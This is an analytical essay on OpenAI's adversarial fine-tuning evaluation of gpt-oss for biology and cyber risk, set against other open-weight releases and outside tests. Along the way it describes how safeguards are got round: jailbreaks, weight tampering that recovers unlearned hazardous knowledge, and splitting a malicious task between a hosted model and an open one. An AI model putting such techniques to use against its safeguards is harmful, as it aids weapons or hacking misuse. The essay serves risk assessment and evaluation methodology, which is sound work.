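On OpenAI's main biology tests, fine-tuned gpt-oss was comparable to Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek R1 on ProtocolQA. On the long-form questions, its score was within the margin of error of the scores of all three comparison models. On TroubleshootingBench, it scored significantly higher than all three.

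The models were not tested on equal terms. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss and let it browse the web, but didn't fine-tune the others and mostly ran them without a browser. The exceptions were SecureBio's tests, in which DeepSeek R1 had a browser, and a comparison with Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on R1. The other models also refused some of the long-form questions. OpenAI used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get answers, which may be worse than the answers anti-refusal training would have produced.

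Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they are underestimating the other models' worst case. Invented scores show what this does to the comparison. Suppose that a new model scores 54 as released and 60 after fine-tuning, while an existing model scores 57 as released:

| Comparison | New model | Existing model | New model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new model fine-tuned | 60 | 57 | +3 |
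| Both fine-tuned; existing model gains 6 | 60 | 63 | −3 |
| Both fine-tuned; existing model gains 1 | 60 | 58 | +2 |
| Neither fine-tuned | 54 | 57 | −3 |

An attacker can fine-tune either model, so the marginal risk depends on the rows where both are fine-tuned. Fine-tuning only the new model gives a lead of 3 points, which is too high in both cases. This comparison overstates the lead whenever fine-tuning would have improved the existing model. OpenAI's method is therefore biased towards finding that gpt-oss adds risk. If the measured lead is small despite this bias, the true lead is probably smaller, and there may be none.

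This protection disappears if the developer fine-tunes neither model. In the last row, the new model seems to be 3 points behind, but it would be 2 points ahead if the existing model gained only 1 point from fine-tuning. The version of OpenAI's marginal claim that leaves out fine-tuning has this weakness, as does Wallace and colleagues' comparison of the released gpt-oss without browsing with the other models as released. That comparison is a fair test of the models as released, but it doesn't show which would be more dangerous after an attacker fine-tuned it. The comparison that uses the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss better supports OpenAI's answer.

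TroubleshootingBench is the weak point in that answer. Even the original gpt-oss scored significantly higher than the other open models, so the lead didn't come from fine-tuning. The bias in OpenAI's method probably doesn't explain much of the lead either, because fine-tuning barely raised gpt-oss's score and might do as little for the other models. The test also measures protocol debugging, the skill that OpenAI refused to leave out of its criteria. All the models scored well below the experts, so the lead may have little practical value to an attacker. But "no significant advance" is harder to defend for this skill than for the others, and OpenAI doesn't say how large a lead would count as significant.

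### Two models that arrived during the assessment

OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, the strongest open model available to it at the time. It later added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which came out partway through the comparison. OpenAI writes in the model card that these two models were strong enough that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art in biology.

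If DeepSeek R1 had been the only comparison, the marginal risk of gpt-oss would have looked higher, because the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally beat R1 in SecureBio's assessment. Part of that lead may have arisen because R1 was not fine-tuned and had problems with its browsing software. Even so, the same gpt-oss weights, released a few weeks earlier, could have looked like a modest advance in what open models can do in biology, because marginal risk depends on which other open models are already available.

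OpenAI also had less outside evidence for its conclusion after the two new models came out, because SecureBio had finished its analysis by then and tested neither. OpenAI ran the follow-up comparisons itself and found both models competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

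## Checking whether the estimate is a worst case

OpenAI's comparisons with o3 and other open models both assume that fine-tuning brought gpt-oss close to the most an attacker could get out of it. In the model card, OpenAI says it tested biology under "maximum elicitation conditions", meant to show the upper bound of what the model can do, but it calls its hacking scores probable lower bounds. Strictly speaking, the scores in both domains are lower bounds, and how close they are to the model's maximum depends on how hard the testers tried and how many different methods they used.

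### Lower bounds and ceilings

If a fine-tuned model answers a question correctly, someone can get that answer from the weights. A wrong answer shows only that one method didn't work, and another team might succeed with more data, a better scaffold or a technique that doesn't exist yet. The true maximum is therefore at least as high as the best score so far and may be much higher.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that omits how the tester elicited the result is a claim about only one test configuration. It cites Apollo Research's observation that models that fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed with them. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that developers should publish their results as lower bounds and disclose the conditions that produced them. It also recommends doing this testing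 before an open-weight release, because developers will have no control afterwards.

Testing with prompts alone can give a very loose lower bound on the knowledge an attacker could recover. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to make a small open model, Llama 3 8B, unlearn hazardous biology. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or internal calculations. The unlearning method with the best overall rating cut the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, while the best attack on the model itself raised it to 66%.

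In these experiments, fine-tuning recovered more knowledge than the best prompts did. A tester can therefore use a fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate of what someone could do with prompts. But it isn't an upper bound on what a better fine-tuning run could do, and better fine-tuning is the threat that matters for gpt-oss.

Che and colleagues compare their approach to structural engineering, where designers make buildings strong enough to hold several times the intended load. The comparison is only partly apt, because nobody can predict how good attackers' methods will be in two years, whereas an engineer can work out roughly how much weight a floor will carry.

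A simple calculation shows why a few attempts by one team can't settle the matter. Suppose that a developer makes *n* serious attempts to raise a score and that attackers later make *m* attempts. If every attempt is equally likely to be the best, the chance that the best one belongs to an attacker is:

*m* / (*n* + *m*)

With five attempts by the developer and five by attackers, the chance that an attacker makes the strongest attempt is 50%. With 45 by attackers, it is 90%. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Very few of the people who download it will try to make it dangerous, but 45 serious attempts over several years is plausible. Most attackers will have worse tools than OpenAI, which lowers the chance, but some later ones may have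 better tools, which would raise it.

The formula gives the chance that someone beats the developer's score but not by how much. For that, it helps to know whether the scores had levelled off. In this invented example, two developers fine-tune different models for a test with an indicative threshold of 50, doubling the training data each time:

| Training data | First developer's score | Second developer's score |
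|---|---|---|
| Original amount | 35 | 45 |
| Twice as much | 41 | 47 |
| Four times as much | 47 | 47 |

Both developers could truthfully report a best score of 47. The first model would probably pass 50 if someone doubled the data once more. The second probably wouldn't, at least with this method and this kind of data.

A developer can reasonably treat its best score as an approximate ceiling if several different methods have levelled off near it, the developer has spent at least as much as the assumed attacker could, and capable outsiders have tried to beat the score and failed. The test also has to be able to register further improvement, because otherwise scores will level off even while the model is getting better.

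### Where the gpt-oss scores levelled off

The cybersecurity scores barely changed whichever training or selection method OpenAI tried. They appear to have levelled off, but OpenAI used the same basic tools throughout, so one flaw in the set-up could have held back every method.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they share a weakness. Che and colleagues found that three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in how well their 11 attacks worked, so running all 11 gave much less independent evidence than 11 unrelated attacks would have. The main factor separated deliberate fine-tuning attacks from the rest. A tester would learn more from a few very different methods than from many similar ones. For gpt-oss, the most useful addition would have been a much better scaffold, because OpenAI varied the training more than the tools.

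Repeated attempts are an exception to the levelling off. OpenAI's pass@k estimate implies that the score keeps rising with more attempts, but by less each time.

There is less evidence for biology. OpenAI trained the biology version only with reinforcement learning. The biology data added little and voting added nothing, which suggests that the model was near the limit of what these methods could do. But Wallace and colleagues don't report how the scores changed with the amount of data, so readers can't tell which of the two hypothetical developers OpenAI resembles.

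They also give the attacker's budget but not what OpenAI spent. A model that stopped improving after $5 million of training would be much better evidence of a ceiling than one that stopped after $50,000. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, has a criterion for whether elicitation matches the effort real attackers would make. It suggests, in comments on one company's policy, stating how much compute goes into fine-tuning. OpenAI could publish that figure for gpt-oss without helping an attacker.

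### Who reviewed the method and what OpenAI changed

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang to review its method. Kang has co-written several studies of AI agents that exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had labelled high urgency.

METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and published its own count of what happened to them:

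| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented | Urgent ones implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 | None made |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| **Total** | **17** | **8** | **5 of 6** |

METR writes that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's own table lists eight. The difference may come from the recommendation to publish clear criteria for High capability, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR counts as only partly addressed.

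The two organisations' totals also can't be reconciled by subtracting one from the other, because that would leave SecureBio and Kang with five recommendations between them, six of them urgent. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI merged overlapping suggestions and counted a merged suggestion as urgent if any reviewer had labelled it urgent.

METR's table shows that OpenAI carried out all four urgent recommendations on elicitation, which is encouraging. METR's remaining concern is about the thresholds for High, not about how hard OpenAI tried to raise the scores. Test coverage is less encouraging, because OpenAI ran only two of the six additional tests that METR suggested, and fine-tuning can't reveal a dangerous skill that no test measures. Wallace and colleagues accept that gpt-oss may have unintended effects in areas they didn't measure.

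OpenAI groups its changes into ten entries in its appendix. Six involve new training or testing, such as extra data on protocol debugging, an updated virology test and a check that the training settings were the best available. The other four mainly clarify the reporting, for instance by explaining who the human experts were, which helps readers judge the estimate but doesn't bring it closer to the worst case.

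OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations. One was to let the model choose the best of several attempts in every test, and another was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds. The third, from a reviewer, was to estimate how well a hosted model and an open model would perform together if an attacker used the open one wherever the hosted one refused. OpenAI replied that hosted models refused almost none of its test questions apart from the Gryphon ones, so the result would show little about real malicious tasks.

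That reply is fair for the harmless laboratory questions, because hosted models refuse few of them and so leave few for an open model to answer instead. It is less convincing for the Gryphon questions, which are openly about causing harm. OpenAI could have run the comparison on those questions and got at least one estimate of what gpt-oss adds for someone who also uses hosted models.

### What the review can vouch for

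METR calls its work a review of methodology. OpenAI limited the scope to recommendations about elicitation or additional tests relevant to catastrophic risk that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. For the High criteria, OpenAI asked METR to check only whether the justifications were clear, not whether they were valid.

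The reviewers saw a good deal that the public can't. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and an hour to question the researchers. METR also received transcripts of a model's attempts at the tests. But the transcripts and the first results came from o4-mini, a hosted model that OpenAI had fine-tuned in the same way. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments later, taking the reviewers' recommendations into account.

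Because of this order, the reviewers couldn't shape their advice around a result for gpt-oss that they or OpenAI wanted. But they also had to advise on the method before they could see how gpt-oss failed. A reviewer who had read its hacking transcripts might have noticed the trouble with time limits and asked for a better scaffold. METR read the published paper and checked how OpenAI had responded only after the model was released.

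METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required it to get OpenAI's approval for its account. METR says that OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions but did lead to one material edit. In discussing OpenAI's response on the criteria for High, METR had originally mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because it treats drafts as confidential. The edit is small, but it concerns the one urgent recommendation that METR considers unfinished, and readers can't find out how the draft differed from the published paper.

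METR's review is good evidence that OpenAI's plan was sensible and that the company improved it after criticism. It doesn't show that the training went well, that the scores are right or that gpt-oss is below High, because METR neither trained a model nor ran the tests. SecureBio tested the fine-tuned biology model, so its findings are the best outside check on the biology result, although OpenAI did the fine-tuning. OpenAI describes no comparable outside test of the fine-tuned hacking model.

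The paper was also peer reviewed and accepted for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Peer reviewers can judge whether the argument follows from the reported results, but they couldn't have repeated the experiments from what OpenAI published. Wallace and colleagues originally wrote in the abstract that the results contributed to the decision to release the model, but in the conference version they write that the results led them to believe the net new harm from the release "is limited". The new wording is a direct claim about risk, but the abstract lists the same results as before.

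### How much more data could add

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they might have fallen short of the model's full capability. The first is that their training sets were small and covered the necessary skills unevenly. For example, the hacking data included many cryptography puzzles but no real, previously unknown software flaws.

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, a later study, gives some idea of how much the fine-tuning data can matter. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, on a stronger hosted model's answers to harmless questions, then tested them on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. They started from versions with refusals already removed, so any gain came from greater skill rather than greater willingness.

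They measured the gain as the share of the gap between the weaker and stronger models that fine-tuning closed:

share recovered = (fine-tuned score − original score) / (stronger model's score − original score)

If the original model scores 20, the fine-tuned model 40 and the stronger model 70, fine-tuning has recovered 20 points of a 50-point gap, or 40%. In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B recovered about 39% of the gap between itself and an unrestricted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gain grew with the amount of data and the strength of the hosted model. Training directly on harmful answers worked even better, which suggests that the hosted model's safeguards gave some protection.

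This is a much larger effect than OpenAI saw from its biology data. The two results don't conflict, because Llama 3.3 70B had a lot to learn from a clearly stronger model, while gpt-oss was already close to o3 on several biology tests. An attacker in August 2025 would probably have gained only a few points in biology from more data of the kind OpenAI used. Stronger hosted models have appeared since then, and if the pattern holds for gpt-oss, an attacker could gain more from them. The limit on data may therefore matter more each year.

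Kaunismaa and colleagues also found that rubrics that count technical keywords, a common way of marking long answers, missed most mistakes. They inserted realistic mistakes into good answers and checked whether the scores fell. The rubrics caught 10.5% of the mistakes, while a method that compared the steps with those in reference answers caught 50.9%. The rubrics agreed with human experts about which of two answers was better 75% of the time, compared with 72% for a rule that always chose the longer answer.

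OpenAI also used rubrics to mark the Gryphon questions. Its rubrics were more detailed than keyword lists, and it checked the marking against an expert's, so they may have worked much better. But if they missed many mistakes, the score of 71.5 could be too generous, and the fine-tuned model could have become more accurate without its score rising. Experts could settle whether it did by comparing a sample of answers from before and after the biology training without knowing which was which.

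### How much a better scaffold could add

The second reason the estimate may not be a worst case is that the scaffold was basic. Wallace and colleagues suggest dividing a task among several agents, adding specialised security software, and using another model to judge the answers.

Improvements like these can be very cheap. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent on a fixed compute budget. With eight H100-hours and no outside help, they raised the agent's score on a set of CTF challenges by more than 40% relative to its starting score. At the October 2025 rental price of $1.70 per H100-hour, this costs about $14. The smallest budget in OpenAI's threat model would buy more than 70,000 times as much compute.

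A relative gain of 40% would raise a score from 50% to 70%, but from 10% only to 14%, and would leave a score of zero unchanged. It therefore can't be applied directly to gpt-oss, which solved none of the cyber ranges unaided. Wei and colleagues also used a different set of challenges, and OpenAI's own attempts to improve the hacking scores gained at most four points.

Wei and colleagues argue that hacking agents are unusually easy to improve because an attacker can check whether an attack worked and use the result to build a better version. They distinguish environments where the effects of earlier actions persist from those where the attacker can start afresh. OpenAI's CTF tests are closer to the second kind, so OpenAI had the most room there to improve the agent between attempts.

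The simple scaffold probably lowered the hacking scores more than any other weakness that Wallace and colleagues list. A better scaffold could easily close the three-point gap between gpt-oss and o3. That wouldn't necessarily bring gpt-oss to the High threshold, since OpenAI judged o3 to be far below it and a better scaffold might raise o3's score too. A large improvement on the ranges would be more worrying than one on the CTF challenges, because the ranges require the model to plan and finish a whole operation.

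The scaffold probably matters less for biology, because the tests consist of questions and the model already had the most useful tool, a browser. Long design work may be an exception. SecureBio tested it, but OpenAI has published no scores for it.

### How much missing knowledge could add

Wallace and colleagues' third reason is that they didn't pre-train the model further, for instance on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. Their comparison with o4-mini is some evidence that further pre-training wouldn't have produced a large gain, but it tested only the effect of halving some biology data.

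That evidence does not show that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, although Casper and colleagues read it that way. They also cite several studies in which filtering the training data greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats. If OpenAI's filters had a similar effect on some topics, an attacker who trained the model on the removed documents might gain more than the o4-mini comparison suggests.

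A browser can make up for some of this missing knowledge. Casper and colleagues describe earlier work by O'Brien in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a document containing the answer. The fine-tuned gpt-oss could search for such documents, so extra pre-training might help little with facts that are easy to find online. The extra training could help more if knowing a subject helps a model search for the right things, as it does for people. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

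The effect of added pre-training is therefore harder to estimate than the effect of more data or a better scaffold, and it is the most expensive of the three to test. A developer could get a first estimate by training a small model on the filtered documents and checking whether its scores rise more than they would with browsing alone.

### How much a second model could add

Wallace and colleagues also mention combining gpt-oss with other models. Kaunismaa and colleagues cite research in which attackers split a malicious task between a hosted model and an open one and completed work that neither model could do alone. The hosted model did the difficult but harmless-looking parts, and the open model did the parts the hosted one would refuse.

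A low score is weaker evidence of low risk if an attacker can combine the model with others. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss did badly at finding mistakes in protocols. An attacker could take many of those questions to a stronger hosted model, which would usually answer them because they look like ordinary laboratory work. The attacker would then need gpt-oss only for the openly harmful questions, on which the helpful-only version did well. How much this adds to the risk depends on whether the hosted model's provider would notice the pattern, which can't be determined by testing gpt-oss alone.

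### Attempts by outsiders

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's experiment directly because OpenAI has published neither the fine-tuned weights nor its internal training data. OpenAI has a good reason to withhold the weights, since anyone who downloaded them could skip the fine-tuning. But without the weights and data, readers have to trust OpenAI's account of the training, apart from what SecureBio could observe in the finished model.

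Other teams can still fine-tune the released weights and see whether they get higher scores. None of the outside experiments described above did this. Che and colleagues published before gpt-oss existed, as did Wei and colleagues, and Kaunismaa and colleagues used other open models. Their results show that training data and tools can make a large difference, but they don't show whether OpenAI's estimate for gpt-oss is too low.

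Some outside researchers have tested newer and stronger open models. According to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, researchers from several institutions, including Brown University, evaluated Kimi K2.5 in April 2026 and fine-tuned it with less than $500 of compute. The smallest budget in OpenAI's threat model is 2,000 times that $500 figure. An experiment of this size helps judge what a hobbyist could do, but it is far too small to find the most that such a model could do.

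Much of the other recent testing measures whether models refuse harmful requests. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) reports that a pilot study by his organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, found almost no guardrails left in open-weight models whose refusals had been removed. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that even low-skill attackers could get past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards nearly every time. Neither finding affects OpenAI's estimate, which already assumes that the attacker can remove all refusals.

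*TamperBench* (2026) aims to make such tests easier to compare by combining methods of altering models, defences against tampering and standard measures in one toolkit. It measures both how readily an altered model complies with harmful requests and how well it does on a general benchmark, which can show whether a cheap modification leaves the model useful. To estimate the worst case in biology, a tester would also need specialised training data and tests like SecureBio's.

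Casper and colleagues write that gpt-oss is, to their knowledge, the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They argue that the field has no standard procedure for such tests. Results can change with the training settings, the data and the kind of modification, and trying every combination would take too many resources. They warn that, without common tests, developers may miss dangerous capabilities or adopt superficial safeguards that happen to do well on their chosen tests.

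To try to beat OpenAI's estimate directly, an outside team would start from the released gpt-oss-120b weights, with a stated budget and a scaffold it had built itself. SecureBio could run its four biology tests on the fine-tuned model, since it already has the earlier scores for comparison. If the new scores were only a point or two higher, OpenAI's estimate would look much more like a worst case. If they were 10 or 15 points higher, the comparison with o3 would no longer support the claim that fine-tuned gpt-oss is below High in biology. The outside team might have to keep its weights and some of its data private, as OpenAI did, but it could safely publish its budget and scores.

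## Releases that report only the model as shipped

OpenAI's fine-tuning test was partly a response to how other developers had assessed their open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues write that, for recent releases, developers had estimated possible harms by reporting how often a model refused unsafe prompts. They cite the 2024 reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples.

The charge is too broad for Llama 3, because Meta's report also describes uplift studies, in which volunteers worked on hacking or weapons-planning tasks with or without the model. Such studies can measure whether a model helps people, which a refusal rate can't, but not how much the model would help after an attacker had retrained it. Meta's evidence therefore differs from OpenAI's only in degree.

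To judge any such test, a reader needs to know both the method and the version of the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods of testing for misuse: automated questions and tasks, manual red-teaming by experts, and uplift trials with human participants. Testers can apply any of these to the shipped model, a helpful-only version or an adversarially fine-tuned one. An expert who spends a week testing a model that refuses half of all requests will learn much less about its knowledge than one who spends a week with the helpful-only version, but a summary could describe both tests as expert red-teaming.

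For a hosted model, testing the released version is good practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' published tests, notes that Anthropic ran its final safety evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released. Customers use that version, so testing an earlier one could miss something. For an open-weight model, the same test covers only people who use the weights unmodified.

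### What developers reported

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI notes that Z.ai published coding results for GLM-5.2 but none for cyber capability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads.

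Z.ai contributed to a much stricter standard, the framework by Tse and colleagues, under which a model is assessed by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it. The results Z.ai published for GLM-5.2 aren't enough for that assessment, although the company may have run unpublished tests.

Commercial incentives may explain part of the gap, since good coding scores attract customers and a chapter on misuse probably doesn't. Two months later, cyber skill had become a selling point too. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai reported that its next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, and beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Such a score is some evidence of the model's ability, but a developer that publishes it has not made a claim about risk.

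Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026. *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (Willison, 2026) describes it as a 30-billion-parameter model under the Apache 2.0 licence. Meta says it assessed Glimmer under its own standards for open weights. This is more informative than a refusal rate, but readers also need to know which version Meta tested and what kind of attacker it considered.

An assessment of a related hosted model would not fill the gap. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers the first Muse Spark, which Meta did not release as open weights. Meta concluded that deploying it in its assistant, Meta AI, left acceptable residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Meta could reasonably reuse the capability results if Muse Spark was the stronger model in every dangerous domain and Meta had tested it without refusals. It could not reuse the conclusion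 about residual risk, because that may depend on safeguards that run on Meta's servers.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that Beam's chemical knowledge is at the level of general, publicly available science and comparable to that of other open-weight models. It concludes that Beam does not increase the scale, sophistication or accessibility of harmful activity. It also gives weight to real-world barriers to misuse and to the wide availability of similar models.

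These considerations support the conclusion to different degrees. Beam's level of knowledge is relevant to absolute risk, but fine-tuning could increase that knowledge. The comparison with other models is relevant to marginal risk, and is fair only if the testers treated all the models alike. Barriers such as the difficulty of obtaining materials are weak evidence about Beam in particular, because they reduce the danger from every model by a similar amount, and a developer could cite them just as well for a model that knew far more chemistry.

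The table below compares these releases with gpt-oss. "Not checked" marks points that a reader would have to look up in the developer's release documents.

| Model | Released | Condition the developer tested | Attacker stated | Claim about risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Shipped, helpful-only and adversarially fine-tuned | Skilled, with a seven-figure compute budget; can't train a comparable model from scratch | Below High in biology and cybersecurity after fine-tuning; no significant advance on other open models in biology |
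| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | None stated for cyber capability or safeguards, according to CAISI | Not checked | Not checked |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Not checked | Not checked | Assessed under Meta's own standards for open weights |
| Beam | 2026 | Not checked | Not checked | Chemical knowledge comparable to other open-weight models; no gain in harmful activity |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra | By July 2026 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
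| Gemma 4, Mistral Large 4, Qwen models | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Casper and colleagues found that gpt-oss was unique in this respect, but their finding doesn't cover models released after they wrote. It also concerns only what developers reported, and they may have done more than they reported.

Developers have a good reason to withhold some results. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* points out that secrecy may keep hazardous information from spreading, but also makes it harder for outsiders to check the quality of a test or compare it with others. Naming the version tested and the attacker assumed would take a few sentences and give an attacker nothing useful. Leaving out those two details is therefore hard to justify on security grounds, though it doesn't prove that the developer skipped the test.

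### Outside tests of unmodified models

Outsiders have tested several of these models without changing their weights. CAISI gives the clearest account of its test conditions in its evaluation of GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, with the trained-in refusals intact and no added filters. Anyone who hosts the model unchanged gets the same configuration. CAISI tried to get around the refusals using only prompts.

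CAISI wrote 30 cyber requests, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI applied the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks tended to make the model's answers less detailed. The model refused none of the 10 tasks CAISI then gave it from ExploitBench, in which an AI agent tries to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack.

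Ten tasks are a small sample. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of 10 about 6% of the time. But the contrast with the 30 requests is large, and CAISI has a plausible explanation for it. The requests stated a harmful purpose, whereas an ExploitBench task looks like ordinary security research.

The same explanation helps reconcile CAISI's findings with those of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks with both harmless and harmful uses, and the model refused none. Each result depends heavily on how the testers worded their tasks, so a reader who saw only SaferAI's might think that GLM-5.2 had no safeguards, and one who saw only CAISI's 30 requests might think that it had good ones.

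CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models it had tested but much more often than American ones. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra filters on, as they are for the public, but tested GLM-5.2 as weights alone. The comparison fairly represents what users encounter, but part of the gap comes from the difference between hosting a model and releasing its weights.

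CAISI's biology test also measures only whether a model complies and how much detail it gives, so a detailed wrong answer would look as worrying as a detailed correct one. CAISI did measure general science knowledge, and GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on the hardest part of GPQA. Neither result shows how much the model knows about making a biological threat, which OpenAI's Gryphon questions were meant to measure.

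For cybersecurity, CAISI measured ability as well as willingness. It gives these scores, in per cent, for GLM-5.2 and three hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (steps towards a working attack) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (285 difficult challenges) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

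CAISI switched off the hosted models' extra filters for these tests, so the filters did not lower the models' scores. It also ran every model in a simple scaffold with a fixed budget, such as 300 messages for each ExploitBench task. An attacker with a private copy of GLM-5.2 could run it for longer.

Small changes to the set-up can affect a score, so as-shipped scores from different testers may not be comparable. On mathematics, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which only tells the model how to lay out its answer and asks how confident it is. Scores were 5–10% lower without it.

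Other testers reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2's cyber skills. CAISI judged them close to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on its narrow cyber tasks and to Opus 4.5, which is three months older, on others. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* puts the model in a similar range to Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but finds it less reliable. Irregular is the security firm that was called Pattern Labs when it tested o3.

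This agreement makes it fairly certain what the unmodified model could do in mid-2026. Irregular's remark about reliability suggests where further training might help. GLM-5.2 solved none of Irregular's open-ended research tasks, but it inspected source code, built its own tools and made partial progress that Irregular considered relevant to real research. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so it works best on tasks that a model already solves occasionally. Further training may therefore improve an unreliable model more than one that never succeeds. An attacker who can retry in private also doesn't need much reliability.

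The American and British institutes also tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that K3 attempted 41 ExploitBench tasks and never managed to run code of the attacker's choosing, the worst result the test measures. The strongest proprietary models did so 20 times on average with their safeguards switched off. The article says this suggests that alarm about the cyber skills of open models may exceed the threat.

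That conclusion is reasonable for K3 as the institutes ran it. A score of 0 out of 41 is strong evidence that the model lacked some skill it needed in that set-up. It is weaker evidence about a fine-tuned K3, and weaker still about other open models, such as GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had trained specifically for this kind of work.

Companies with a stake in the result have also run tests. The cloud company Ubicloud commissioned *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) from the firm Superagent. The study found that Claude Opus 4.8 resisted attacks much better than the three open models, and it attributes part of the gap to what the models reveal in their visible reasoning. It also says that dedicated independent studies of open-weight models barely exist. CAISI's assessment from the same month includes refusal tests of DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, but the study's general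 point still seems fair.

Anthropic tested the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a model from its competitor Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated attacks, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. The exact rate hardly matters for an attacker willing to alter the weights.

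### What a refusal rate leaves unknown

A high refusal rate hides a model's ability. Suppose that a model refuses a share *r* of a set of dangerous questions and would get a share *c* right if it answered them all. If it is no more likely to refuse the questions it knows than the ones it doesn't, its score as shipped is:

*s* = (1 − *r*) × *c*

A tester could try to estimate the hidden ability as *c* = *s* / (1 − *r*). The invented results below show why this stops working as refusals rise. All the models are given the same 100 questions, and the first three each get half of their answers right.

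| Refused | Answered | Correct | Estimated ability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| 80 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 27% to 73% |
| 98 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 1% to 99% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | No estimate possible | 0% to 100% |

The better a model's refusals work, the less its score as shipped shows about what it could do without them. OpenAI was in the situation shown in the last row with the Gryphon questions, and it had to remove the refusals to find out that the model could score 62.5. The estimate is probably also biased, because a model tends to refuse the most dangerous questions, so the few it answers are milder than the test as a whole.

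In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured this hidden ability directly by testing Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with and without their safeguards. The gap in dangerous capability between the two versions widened as the models got larger. A large model with a 98% refusal rate therefore probably has more hidden dangerous capability than a small model with the same rate.

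A low refusal rate shows that the safeguards are weak and that casual misusers will meet little resistance. Readers can mistake it for evidence that the model knows something dangerous, but a tiny model that answers every question wrongly also has a refusal rate of zero.

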